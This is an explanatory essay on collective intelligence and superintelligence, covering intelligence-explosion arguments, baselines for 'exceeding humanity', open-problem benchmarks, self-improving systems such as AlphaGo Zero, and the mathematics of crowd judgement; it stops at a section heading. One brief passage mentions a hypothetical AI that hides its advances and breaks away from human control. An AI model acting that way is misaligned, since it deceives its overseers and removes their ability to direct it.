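# Can humanity exceed its own collective capabilities? Collective intelligence as a path to superintelligence

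## What it would mean for humanity to exceed its own capabilities

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems. The group may consist of people, machines or both, and it may do better or worse than its best member would alone. Psychologists, economists, anthropologists and computer scientists study it in groups ranging from a few people around a table to all the world's scientists. The largest group is humanity, and what it can achieve depends not only on its eight billion brains but also on languages, libraries, laboratories, firms, machines, and the habits and laws that let strangers work together. Collective capability is what a group can achieve with its members, shared knowledge, tools and institutions combined. For example, the aviation industry builds hundreds of jet airliners every year, although no single person could build one from raw ore.

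Collective capability has grown enormously over history. Some writers expect it to keep growing until civilisation, or something civilisation builds, can do far more than people can now do together. They usually call the result superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds across virtually all intellectual domains. Some hope to reach it by organising human minds better, others by building artificial intelligence (AI), and others by combining the two. People disagree about whether any of this is possible, partly because they often mean different things by "exceed".

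### An apparent paradox

Humanity seems unable to exceed its own capabilities, because anything it achieves must already have been within them. If people build a machine that proves theorems beyond the reach of any mathematician, then building that machine was within human capability. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) observed that every invention, idea and theory so far has passed through "the birth canal of the human intellect". It is hard to see how anything produced this way could exceed what humanity was capable of.

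The argument uses "capability" in two senses. One is what a group could do now, with the people, knowledge and tools it has. The other is what the group could eventually do if it kept learning and building indefinitely. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls these direct reach and indirect reach. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that different kinds of superintelligence would have different direct reach but the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. Humanity can never exceed its own indirect reach, because anything it ever does counts as having been within that reach all along. This is true by definition, so it doesn't help predict the future. But humanity often exceeds its earlier direct reach. For example, all the world's governments together could not have landed a person on the Moon within a year in 1900, however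 much they spent, but one government did it in 1969.

A little notation keeps the meanings apart. Let T(X) be the set of tasks that X can complete, where each task comes with a deadline and a budget. Three quite different claims then go by the name of "exceeding":

- A group exceeds its members: T(group) contains tasks that lie outside T(member) for every single member.
- Later humanity exceeds present humanity: T(humanity in 2100), say, contains tasks that lie outside T(humanity in 2026).
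- Humanity builds something that exceeds humanity: for some machine M, T(M) contains tasks that lie outside T(humanity without M).

The airliner shows that groups can exceed their members, but groups also fail at tasks their best member could have done, and the interesting work is finding out when. Humanity has already exceeded its earlier self, and the claim that it will do so again is a forecast. A machine exceeds its builders, by the definition, if it can do even one task outside T(humanity without M). A pocket calculator does this in a trivial way, since no crowd of people with pencils can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a thousandth of a second. People who worry or hope about superintelligence have in mind something much stronger, a machine that can do nearly everything in that set and a great deal besides.

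Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. For example, an experiment in which a team of five outscores its cleverest member shows that a team can outperform the individuals in it, but provides very little evidence about whether civilisation can build something more capable than itself.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms, and three wiki entries on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, summarize his definitions. *Speed superintelligence* (Pablo) describes a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence* (Leo and Pablo) describes a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. *Quality superintelligence* (Pablo and Leo) describes a system that is at least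 as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively far more intelligent.

Bostrom's example of speed superintelligence is a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one, which would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. For quality superintelligence, he asks the reader to imagine a mind as far above the human mind as the human mind is above a chimpanzee's. Collective superintelligence divides a task and does the parts at the same time, so its advantage depends on the kind of task. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

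The phrase "that exists now" in the collective definition covers universities, corporations, governments and humanity itself. Present-day humanity therefore cannot be a collective superintelligence, however far it outstrips any one person, because it would have to outstrip itself. Bostrom fixes the comparison at the early twenty-first century and says explicitly that a different date would give a different answer. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about twelve thousand years ago, and cities, writing and printing have multiplied what those people can do together. He allows that current humanity could count as approaching superintelligence against a Pleistocene baseline. To reach the same standing against today's baseline, humanity would need another change of that size. A 50 per cent rise in population or a better format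 for academic conferences would fall far short.

Bostrom therefore uses two standards. In general he compares a superintelligence with the best individual minds, but he compares a collective superintelligence with the best existing collectives. A large corporation outperforms any individual at a wide range of work and still doesn't meet the second standard, which is why AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls companies superintelligent only in a limited sense. Bostrom's choice is defensible because he wanted a word for a change that has not yet happened, and a definition that humanity already met in 2014 would have been useless for that. But the standard for "superintelligent" varies as a result, so readers have to check what a writer is comparing against.

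A collective superintelligence need not have good sense. Bostrom imagines an organisation that can invent most technologies and run most businesses but neglects precautions against its own destruction, grows explosively for a while and then collapses. By his definition, it could still be a collective superintelligence. Collective capability likewise describes what a group can do, not whether it ought to do it.

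### Learning machines and the intelligence explosion

Most of the recent debate about superintelligence is about AI, particularly language models. A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it calculates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text, mostly written by people, compares each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

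In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) conclude that language models do not understand concepts as people do, because they learn statistical patterns from text without the bodily and social experience that gives words their meaning for people. That may be right, but understanding is separate from capability, since a program can produce a correct proof regardless of what it understands.

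An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, now usually with a language model at its core. Software lets the model search the web, run code or edit files, then returns the results to it as text, and the model chooses the next action. For example, a plain language model used as a chatbot might suggest a repair to a program, while an agent makes the repair, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

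The argument that still underlies most expectations of a sudden leap in intelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes it as a sequence of generations, each of which builds a more intelligent successor.

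Good's argument has a gap. His definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but people design computers in large groups. A modern processor comes out of an industry with many thousands of engineers, who inherit decades of technique and rely on factories that none of them could build alone. A machine somewhat better than the best single designer might still be worse than the industry. If one such machine can exist, then presumably so can a hundred thousand copies of it, and the copies could compete with the industry as a collective. That would close the gap, but it requires an extra premise about how well copies work together. The argument also leaves open how much better each generation is than the last and how long each takes to build. If every improvement is much harder to find than the one before, progress levels off.

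### The choice of baseline

A claim that something exceeds humanity needs to specify which humanity it means, at what date and with which tools. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly quickly, to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". Unlike Good, they compare the machine with all of humanity, and the word "biological" excludes machines from that baseline.

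A 2013 essay in The Conversation, an online magazine written by academics, disputed such warnings because they compared AI with the unaided brain. It argued that people have extended their minds with artefacts since the Stone Age, from red ochre for cave painting through papyrus, the abacus and the printing press to computers, the internet and AI itself. A future AI should therefore be compared with what Francis Heylighen named the "Global Brain", meaning people together with the technologies that connect them. On that comparison, according to the essay, a moment when AI leaves humanity behind becomes much more distant and much less plausible.

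A machine cannot exceed the capabilities of a civilisation that contains it, because the civilisation can do whatever the machine can by running it. This is true however capable the machine is, so it offers no reassurance about AI. What remains of the essay's case is the empirical claim that people would keep contributing something the machines lack, so that the two together could do much more than the machines alone. The essay's evidence for this was the clumsiness of football-playing robots in 2013, which is weak support now.

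The phrase "by running M" also implies that people control M. A civilisation can do what its machines can do only if the machines do what people ask. The essay in The Conversation considers an AI that hides its advances and breaks away from the Global Brain. It would be odd to credit humanity with that AI's abilities, so whether to count a machine as part of civilisation depends partly on who controls it. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

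Humanity with all its tools except the system in question is a baseline between these two extremes. It seems more useful than either, because comparing against it measures what the system adds. It is still awkward to apply, since someone has to decide whether to exclude only the newest AI model, all AI, or all computers, and excluding all computers would return science to something like its condition in the 1930s.

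| Baseline | What counts as humanity | Can a machine exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual (Good) | One person at a time | Yes, and in narrow fields machines already do |
| Biological humanity (Muehlhauser and Salamon) | Everyone, with machines left out | Possibly |
| Humanity minus the system | Everyone, with every tool except the machine under discussion | Possibly, but the bar is higher |
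| Civilisation entire (The Conversation) | Everyone and every tool, the machine included | No, so long as people can direct it |

In the forecasts of Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and the AI company xAI, moving the baseline from one person to all of humanity adds roughly four or five years. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any single human by the end of the year. He also predicted AI "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*, 2026). In June he wrote on X that AI would probably surpass the sum of human intelligence within four or five years (Ratnam, *Elon Musk says AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity*, 2026). In July he told The Economist it would take "around five years" (Nairametrics, *Elon Musk says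 AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years*, 2026).

Suppose that in 2031 an AI system designs a drug that every laboratory working without AI had failed to find. Musk could claim that a machine had done what humanity could not. A proponent of the Global Brain could answer that humanity includes its machines, so humanity had found the drug. They would agree about what happened and disagree only about whether the machine counts as part of humanity, which no experiment could settle.

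Talk of a "sum" of human intelligence adds to the problem, because nobody has a unit for adding it up. A billion people who cannot follow a proof do not add up to one who can, and two people who can follow it may be no better than one. Musk also gave The Economist a version of the claim that could be checked, at least in principle, when he said that AI would be able to do almost everything better than humans. Jephte Ioudom, the founder of a software consultancy, told Nairametrics that this was an overstretch, given the complexity and variety of human brains. That variety is a reason to expect the standard to be hard to meet, but it gives little reason to think that meeting it is impossible.

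Rodriguez Louro and Rodger make a better objection. They point out that most tests of AI compare it with an individual, for example by asking whether it can pass an exam, write an essay or diagnose a disease. Human achievement comes from shared language, peer review, institutions and learning across generations, so a machine that beats a person at an exam has not necessarily beaten the scientific community that set it. This point about baselines is sound, and it rebuts many careless claims. They also call the whole comparison a category error, partly because, they say, AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. That describes a single chatbot better than the groups of AI agents that developers now run together. Even if it were accurate, it would describe how a machine works, while the comparison is about what the machine can do.

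### Problems that nobody has solved

One way to set a collective baseline without arguing over definitions is to give a machine a problem that the whole relevant community has tried and failed to solve. If the machine succeeds, it has solved a problem that people had not solved with all their seminars, libraries and computers.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has built a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems) on this principle. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a pilot version with 14 open problems from research mathematics. Professional mathematicians contributed the problems and graded the importance of a solution to each, from moderately interesting up to a breakthrough. A fairly simple computer program also had to be able to check any proposed answer. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern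 of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23. Checking a candidate is quick. When the benchmark opened, mathematicians believed that such a polynomial existed, but nobody had found one.

The test is no longer hypothetical, because AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). How much a success proves depends on how hard people had tried to solve the problem before. Contributors to the pilot estimated how many mathematicians had made serious attempts on each problem, and their answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. They also estimated how long the best-placed mathematician would need, working full time, for an even chance of success. Those estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, though Epoch AI reports that the contributors thought they might be no better than noise. Still, if only three people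 have tried a problem and the right person might solve it in a month, the lack of a solution is weak evidence that humanity could not solve it. *UQ*, a benchmark of 500 unsolved questions from the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites, extends well beyond mathematics to subjects such as history and science fiction, but a question there may stay open merely because nobody who knew the answer saw it.

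A solution can also be weaker evidence of an AI's ability than it seems. Epoch AI listed in advance several ways this could happen, so that it would not seem to be changing its standards later. The AI may have found an old result that specialists had overlooked, a company may have used a month of supercomputer time on a search that needed little insight, or a human collaborator may have supplied the main idea. The checking program may also accept an answer that misses what the mathematician was after. Checking has proved difficult. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *Open Problems* (2026), the organisation withdrew two problems in July 2026, while expanding the set to 50, because their checkers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough. One of them, about how to tell whether a knot can be undone with a single crossing change, had been the pilot's showcase example of a potential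 breakthrough. Epoch AI withdrew a third problem because it decided on reflection that the problem was not notable enough.

People pass the unsolved-problem test as well. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s after mathematicians had failed to do so for more than three centuries, but nobody considered him a superintelligence. His proof used methods that the mathematical community had spent decades building. A machine that solves one open problem has likewise done something that earlier researchers had not. To show superintelligence, it would have to solve such problems repeatedly and across fields, because superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all intellectual domains.

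The test also does not measure speed. A system that could repeat a year's work by all the world's laboratories in an afternoon would be enormously capable, but it might not solve a single open problem. The test also works only where people can recognise an answer they were unable to find. 12 Grams of Carbon's blog post *Measuring ASI* proposes having the machine set questions whose answers humanity does not know, but still requires that humanity can verify the answers. Much of what civilisation does has no answer of that kind. Running a hospital, ending a strike or getting a harvest to market takes judgement, physical skill and other people's cooperation, and a machine could solve every problem on Epoch AI's list without being able to do any of these things.

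## Whether a maker can make something more capable than itself

Fixing a date and a set of tools for the baseline makes clear what exceeding humanity would mean, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a machine that does so. An old argument concludes that nobody could:

1. A product contains only what its maker put into it.
2. So a product cannot do more than its maker can.
3. So nothing humanity makes can do more than humanity, and humanity cannot exceed itself.

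People can build machines stronger than themselves, such as cranes that lift loads their builders cannot. The same is harder to believe of thinking, because a machine that gives the right answers seems to need somebody who already knew them.

### What the maker puts in

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version of the argument that a maker cannot make something more capable than itself in 1842, in a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Among his replies was that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital machine. So if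 any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have too.

That leaves open whether any digital machine can. Turing then argued that people may do no better by the same standard. Nobody can be certain that their original work did not simply grow from a seed a teacher planted, or follow from well-known principles. A standard that disqualifies machines for learning from others would also disqualify most mathematicians.

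Turing also reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had guessed what they would do without working it out properly. He thought that people who deny this make the mistake, common among philosophers and mathematicians, of assuming that a mind that grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. This is the strongest reply to the argument. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict new ones. Even someone who knows every line of such a program usually has to run it, or do the same arithmetic by hand, to find out what it will answer.

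The word "contains" is ambiguous. Perfect play follows from the rules of chess, so anyone who learns the rules has perfect play in one sense, even though nobody can play perfectly. If a product "contains" everything that follows from its rules, its maker may have put in many abilities that the maker lacks.

Turing also doubted that the maker has to supply everything. He estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program that imitated an adult mind, if none of their work had to be discarded. He suggested instead simulating a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would learn much of what it knew from its teachers and experience, and its programmers might know none of that.

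### Simple machines that build complicated ones

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, applied the claim about makers to machines. If one automaton (a self-operating machine) can build another, it seems that the builder must contain a complete description of the product, plus the machinery to read and follow that description. The builder should therefore be more complicated than the product, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Von Neumann found this plausible, but he pointed out that nature plainly contradicts it, since organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves and complexity has increased over long periods of evolution.

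To see how this could happen, he imagined automata floating in a reservoir of spare parts. His design has three components:

- A constructor, A, builds whatever machine an instruction describes.
- A copier, B, duplicates any instruction.
- A controller, C, has A build the machine, has B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

If someone gives this combination, D, an instruction that describes D, it builds a second D and passes on a copy of the instruction, so D and its instruction reproduce together. The instruction describes only D and doesn't have to describe itself, because B copies it, so there is no vicious circle.

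The instruction can also describe an extra machine, F, which the automaton then builds when it reproduces. If an accident alters the part of the instruction that describes F, the automaton still reproduces, but it and its descendants build a slightly different machine. Von Neumann compared this to a non-lethal mutation.

Von Neumann's constructor can build machines larger and more complicated than itself, because the product's complexity has to be in the instructions, not in the constructor. He took the idea from Turing's proof that a universal machine can imitate any other computing machine, including one twice its size and complexity, if given a description of that machine.

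Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain threshold of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while those above it can reproduce and even build "higher entities". He did not say where the threshold lies, and he called his results very crude steps towards a theory. According to Indiana University's lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for the minimum complexity that evolution by natural selection requires, and he considered copying alone trivial because crystals do it without growing in complexity.

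Von Neumann's scheme refutes the idea that a maker must be at least as complicated as its product. It does not show that the product will be capable, because a complicated machine can be useless. The extra complexity must come either from whoever writes the instruction or from random changes sorted by selection. Evolution works the second way and produced human beings without having any intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no product can be more capable than its maker.

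### A limit on information

The part of the argument that is true can be stated precisely using algorithmic information theory. For a fixed universal computer, K(x) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x, and it measures how much information x contains. A string of a million zeros has a very small K because a short program can print it. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million bits, because the program has to list every result.

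Now suppose that a program p reads an input d and prints x. Then

K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the choice of computer but not on p, d or x. The proof is short. One way to print x is to take the shortest descriptions of p and d, reconstruct both, and run p on d. The shortest way of printing x cannot be longer than that, and c is the length of the few extra instructions needed to do it. (The formula assumes that each program marks its own end, so that the computer can tell where one description stops and the next begins.)

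A computer's output therefore contains at most as much information, in this sense, as its program and input together, plus the constant. If capability were the same as information, a machine's capabilities could never exceed what its makers and data supplied.

But K doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. For example, a perfect player of Go, the board game in which two players surround territory with stones, needs only a short program. From any position, it tries every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game and picks the move that guarantees the best result. With a rule against repeating positions, every game ends, so the method works in principle. Perfect play therefore has hardly more information than the rules of Go. A beginner who knows the rules has almost all the information a perfect player has, but no computer could finish the calculation.

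A library of all possible books would contain less information than one well-chosen book from it, and would be far less useful. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) points out that such a library has zero information content, since a few lines of code would print all of it. Its books would include a cure for every curable disease and a proof of every theorem whose proof fits into a book, but vastly more of them would look just as convincing and be wrong.

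The limit does matter for facts that do not follow from anything the machine has. A sealed machine cannot compute how deep the sea is at a particular spot, or whether a new molecule damages the liver, unless it already has data that settle the question. Otherwise, the machine or somebody else has to take measurements. The results become part of d, which can include measurements that no person has ever read. People are under the same restriction and also have to measure the sea to learn its depth.

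### Getting out more selection than went in

Finding the right book in the library requires selection, and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby based his answer to the argument on that idea. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), he concluded that a machine can outplay its designer if it is built to use information from its own experience. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* makes the same point with two chess programs. A program that relies on the programmer's list of good moves can be no better than the programmer, but one that examines more alternatives than the programmer could and remembers what worked can overtake the programmer.

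Ashby thought the true designer of a learning machine was its builder and the environment that taught it, taken together. On that definition, the claim that no machine exceeds its designer would not limit what people can build, because the designer includes the rest of the world.

Ashby (1956) gave the fuller account in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*. He considered the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, "so it can do no more than he can". In reply, he compared selection to physical power. Medieval engineers knew that no machine worked by a man could give out more work than the man put in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. Ashby wanted a designer's small act of selection to set off a much larger one in the same way.

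He measured selection in bits: choosing one item from N equally likely ones takes log₂N bits. Suppose a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then has to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. The man's 1-bit choice has therefore led to a selection of more than 15 bits. The example illustrates the idea well but is weak proof of it, since somebody had already compiled the directory.

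Ashby's better example was the homeostat, a machine he had built from four interacting boxes of electrical components. When its four needles were not stable at their central positions, it used a table of random numbers to try new internal settings, from about 300,000 combinations, until the needles were stable. Ashby had specified what counted as success, but he had not foreseen which combinations would achieve it.

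The designer of such a machine has to be able to recognise a solution but doesn't have to know one. Generating candidates is easy. Ashby calculated that the molecules colliding in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. The difficulty is testing the candidates in a reasonable time. If a solution has a thousand parts with a hundred possible settings each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no conceivable computer could try them all. But if the machine can test each part separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one per second. So how much a machine can amplify its designer's selection depends heavily on the problem. Ashby hoped to find a stable organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. Recognising such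 a society is easy, but testing a candidate means trying it on a real country or a very good model of one.

### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, testing is easy because a computer can play out a game and count the score. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned from the results of games it played against itself. Its makers gave it the rules, a learning method and a lot of computing power, but no record of human games.

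The program used a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. The network estimated which moves in a board position were promising and which side was likely to win. A search then used these estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. After the games, the program adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had preferred and the actual results. It then played more games with the improved network, so the next searches started from better estimates.

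In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute observes that self-play took AlphaGo Zero from nothing to far beyond human players in three days. Less than two years earlier, the original AlphaGo had started from a large collection of human games. Human players learn from centuries of games and from stronger opponents. As Yudkowsky says, not even the most talented person could reinvent the game alone and then beat the world's masters.

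The information limit held throughout. The finished network was a very long list of numbers, but in principle anyone with the code, the rules and the random choices made during training could regenerate it exactly. If a standard random-number generator supplies those choices, a single short number is enough to reproduce them all. So the finished player can contain little more information than its makers supplied at the start, yet three days of computation made it able to beat every one of them.

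This disproves the claim that a product cannot do more than its maker, at least for Go. The result may not extend to every field. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself because the rules describe the game completely, but nobody can run millions of clinical trials in three days. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system could not overtake human skill at reasoning and scientific investigation in the same way. He adds that humanity also taught itself. But that self-teaching included thousands of years of trials with crops, ships and patients. A faster learner could save much of the thinking time, and perhaps many of the trials, but it would still have to wait for the results of the trials it needed.

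### Chollet's argument from civilisation

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, accepted in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that people may build a machine more intelligent than any one of them. In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet argues that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet. He writes that "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI", not any individual, and that this will take a very long time. But he argues that the resulting AIs will not be able to develop AI greater than themselves, "no more than any of us can." In his view, they will contribute to civilisation as people do, and civilisation will use them to build better ones.

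This argument is much better than Lovelace's because it allows a product to exceed each of its makers and treats the maker in this case as a collective. It also uses the gap Good left by comparing the machine with one person and not with an industry.

Chollet supported it partly by pointing to people with exceptionally high IQs. If brainpower were decisive, he argued, they would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are too alike to show what a very different one could do. Einstein's brain, for example, was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. The same reasoning, he said, would lead someone to conclude that no human could walk on the Moon because even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

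Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. If that settled the matter, it would make little sense to call one mind more capable than another except at a particular task. Yudkowsky responds with the example of a simple rule for predicting tosses of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule estimates the probability of heads on the next toss as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. Averaged over every possible sequence of tosses, the rule does no better than always predicting a 50 per cent chance of heads. But it does well with a coin of any fixed bias, whereas always predicting 73 per cent does well with only one kind of coin. A person can also spot patterns that the rule can't detect,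 such as strict alternation of heads and tails. Because the actual world has many patterns, some methods therefore work across a wider range of problems than others.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the step from "no individual person can do this" to "no individual AI can" needs roughly the premise that if civilisation puts a lot of effort into a problem and gets a certain distance, no single agent can get much further on its own. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo Zero are both counterexamples. Yudkowsky argues that if the premise holds for building AI but not for playing chess, Chollet has to explain why.

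The premise is broader than Chollet needs, and he could give a fairly good explanation without it. A chess program needs little besides the rules and a processor. Someone building a better AI also needs chips, electricity, data and experimental results, most of which come from other people. Chollet makes a similar point when he says that if one part of a system improves itself, other parts will become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed.

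Bottlenecks would slow an AI down, but it could still have advantages that a single person lacks. A person has one brain that runs at a fixed speed, and every child has to start learning from scratch. An AI could run much faster, and people could instantly copy everything it has learned. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, AI researchers think a thousand times faster inside a simulated world, where they have computers but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might then speed up by only a factor of 50, and that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times faster would speed it up by a factor of five at most. Both guesses allow for severe bottlenecks but still put the faster researchers far ahead of any ordinary group.

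The computer scientist Boaz Barak reached a similar conclusion without assuming a genius machine. He agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, but not with its title or its claim that progress is linear. On his blog, Windows on Theory, he argued that simulating a population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if there were more of them and they ran faster. He expected progress to accelerate mainly because people keep using their tools to build better tools. On that view, Chollet may well be right that civilisation, rather than a lone machine, will build each new generation of AI, but this gives no reason to expect the process to be slow or people to keep doing most of the work.

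## Combining many people's judgements

The simplest way to get more out of a group than out of one person is to ask everybody the same question and combine the answers. Elections and juries work this way, and prediction markets and forecasting teams are more elaborate versions. Animals also combine their judgements. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports Jessica Flack's example of monkeys that need to know which of their neighbours would beat them in a fight. Each monkey knows about only some past fights, but openly signals submission to those it considers stronger. Together, the signals rank the monkeys more accurately than one monkey's memory could.

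### Averaging guesses

Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 90, 110 and 130. Their errors are 10, 10 and 30, so their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. The mean of the three guesses is 110, and its squared error is only 100. An identity connects these numbers:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. The guesses lie 20, 0 and 20 away from 110, so the diversity is (400 + 0 + 400)/3 = 266.7, and 366.7 − 266.7 = 100.

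The identity holds for any set of guesses. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the mean, plus the difference between the mean and the truth. Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross-term. The cross-term averages to zero across people because the guesses' differences from the mean add up to zero.

Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. This guarantee is useful when nobody knows who the best guesser is, but it doesn't mean the crowd beats its best member. In the example, the crowd is off by 10, and so are two of its three members. A crowd beats all its members if their errors cancel well enough, as when guesses of 85 and 115 average to the true value of 100.

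The political scientist Scott Page argues in *Making the Difference* that, as a mathematical fact, diversity matters just as much as accuracy in collective predictions. The two terms have equal weight in the identity, but they don't vary independently. If a fourth person guesses 200 sweets, diversity rises from 266.7 to 1,718.75. The average individual error rises even more, to 2,775, so the crowd's guess gets much worse, at 132.5. Diversity helps when people are wrong in different directions, but a wild guess adds diversity without adding information.

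AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of research on groups, describes a 1924 study by Gordon in which people estimated an object's weight. Group averages were more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better than smaller ones.

### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the equivalent result for votes in 1785. Suppose that n people, where n is odd, choose between two answers. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

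P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. For three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, either all three are right or exactly two are, so P = 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With 11 voters, P is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. As n grows, P approaches certainty.

If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time. Voting therefore amplifies the voters' tendency to be right or wrong. It also takes many voters to match one expert. An expert who is right 99 per cent of the time is more reliable than a majority of 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Developers use the same principle when they have a language model answer a question many times and take the most common answer.

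### Errors that people share

Condorcet's theorem depends heavily on voters' errors being independent. Suppose each voter is right 70 per cent of the time on straightforward questions, which make up four-fifths of the total, and 20 per cent of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Each voter is then right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority of 101 such voters gets nearly every straightforward question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time, rather than the 98 per cent it would reach if errors were independent. Adding a million voters wouldn't help, because most of them would get the same misleading questions wrong.

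Averages have a similar limit. Suppose each person's error has variance σ² (the usual measure of spread) and the errors of any two people have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical up to a constant. The variance of the average of n people's guesses is then

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first stays the same, so the variance never falls below r times that of one person. It is as if each error had a part that everyone shares and a private part, and averaging removed only the private part.

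If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n independent judgements has an error variance of σ²/n. If every pair of judges' errors has correlation r, the average has the same variance as one from n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. When r is positive, that number can never exceed 1/r, however large the crowd.

| People in the crowd | Worth at r = 0.01 | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
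|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 judges | 5.3 judges | 1.8 judges |
| 100 | 50.3 judges | 9.2 judges | 2.0 judges |
| 1,000 | 91.0 judges | 9.9 judges | 2.0 judges |
| 8 billion | 100 judges | 10 judges | 2.0 judges |

If people's errors have a correlation of only 0.1, all of humanity is worth no more than ten independent judges. The errors of people who read the same newspapers and learned the same methods at school can easily correlate more than this, and copies of one AI model may well share even more of their mistakes. Adding the rest of the world to a crowd of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 would improve its judgement very little, whereas cutting the correlation to 0.01 would make the crowd worth about nine times as many independent judges.

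### Diversity against ability

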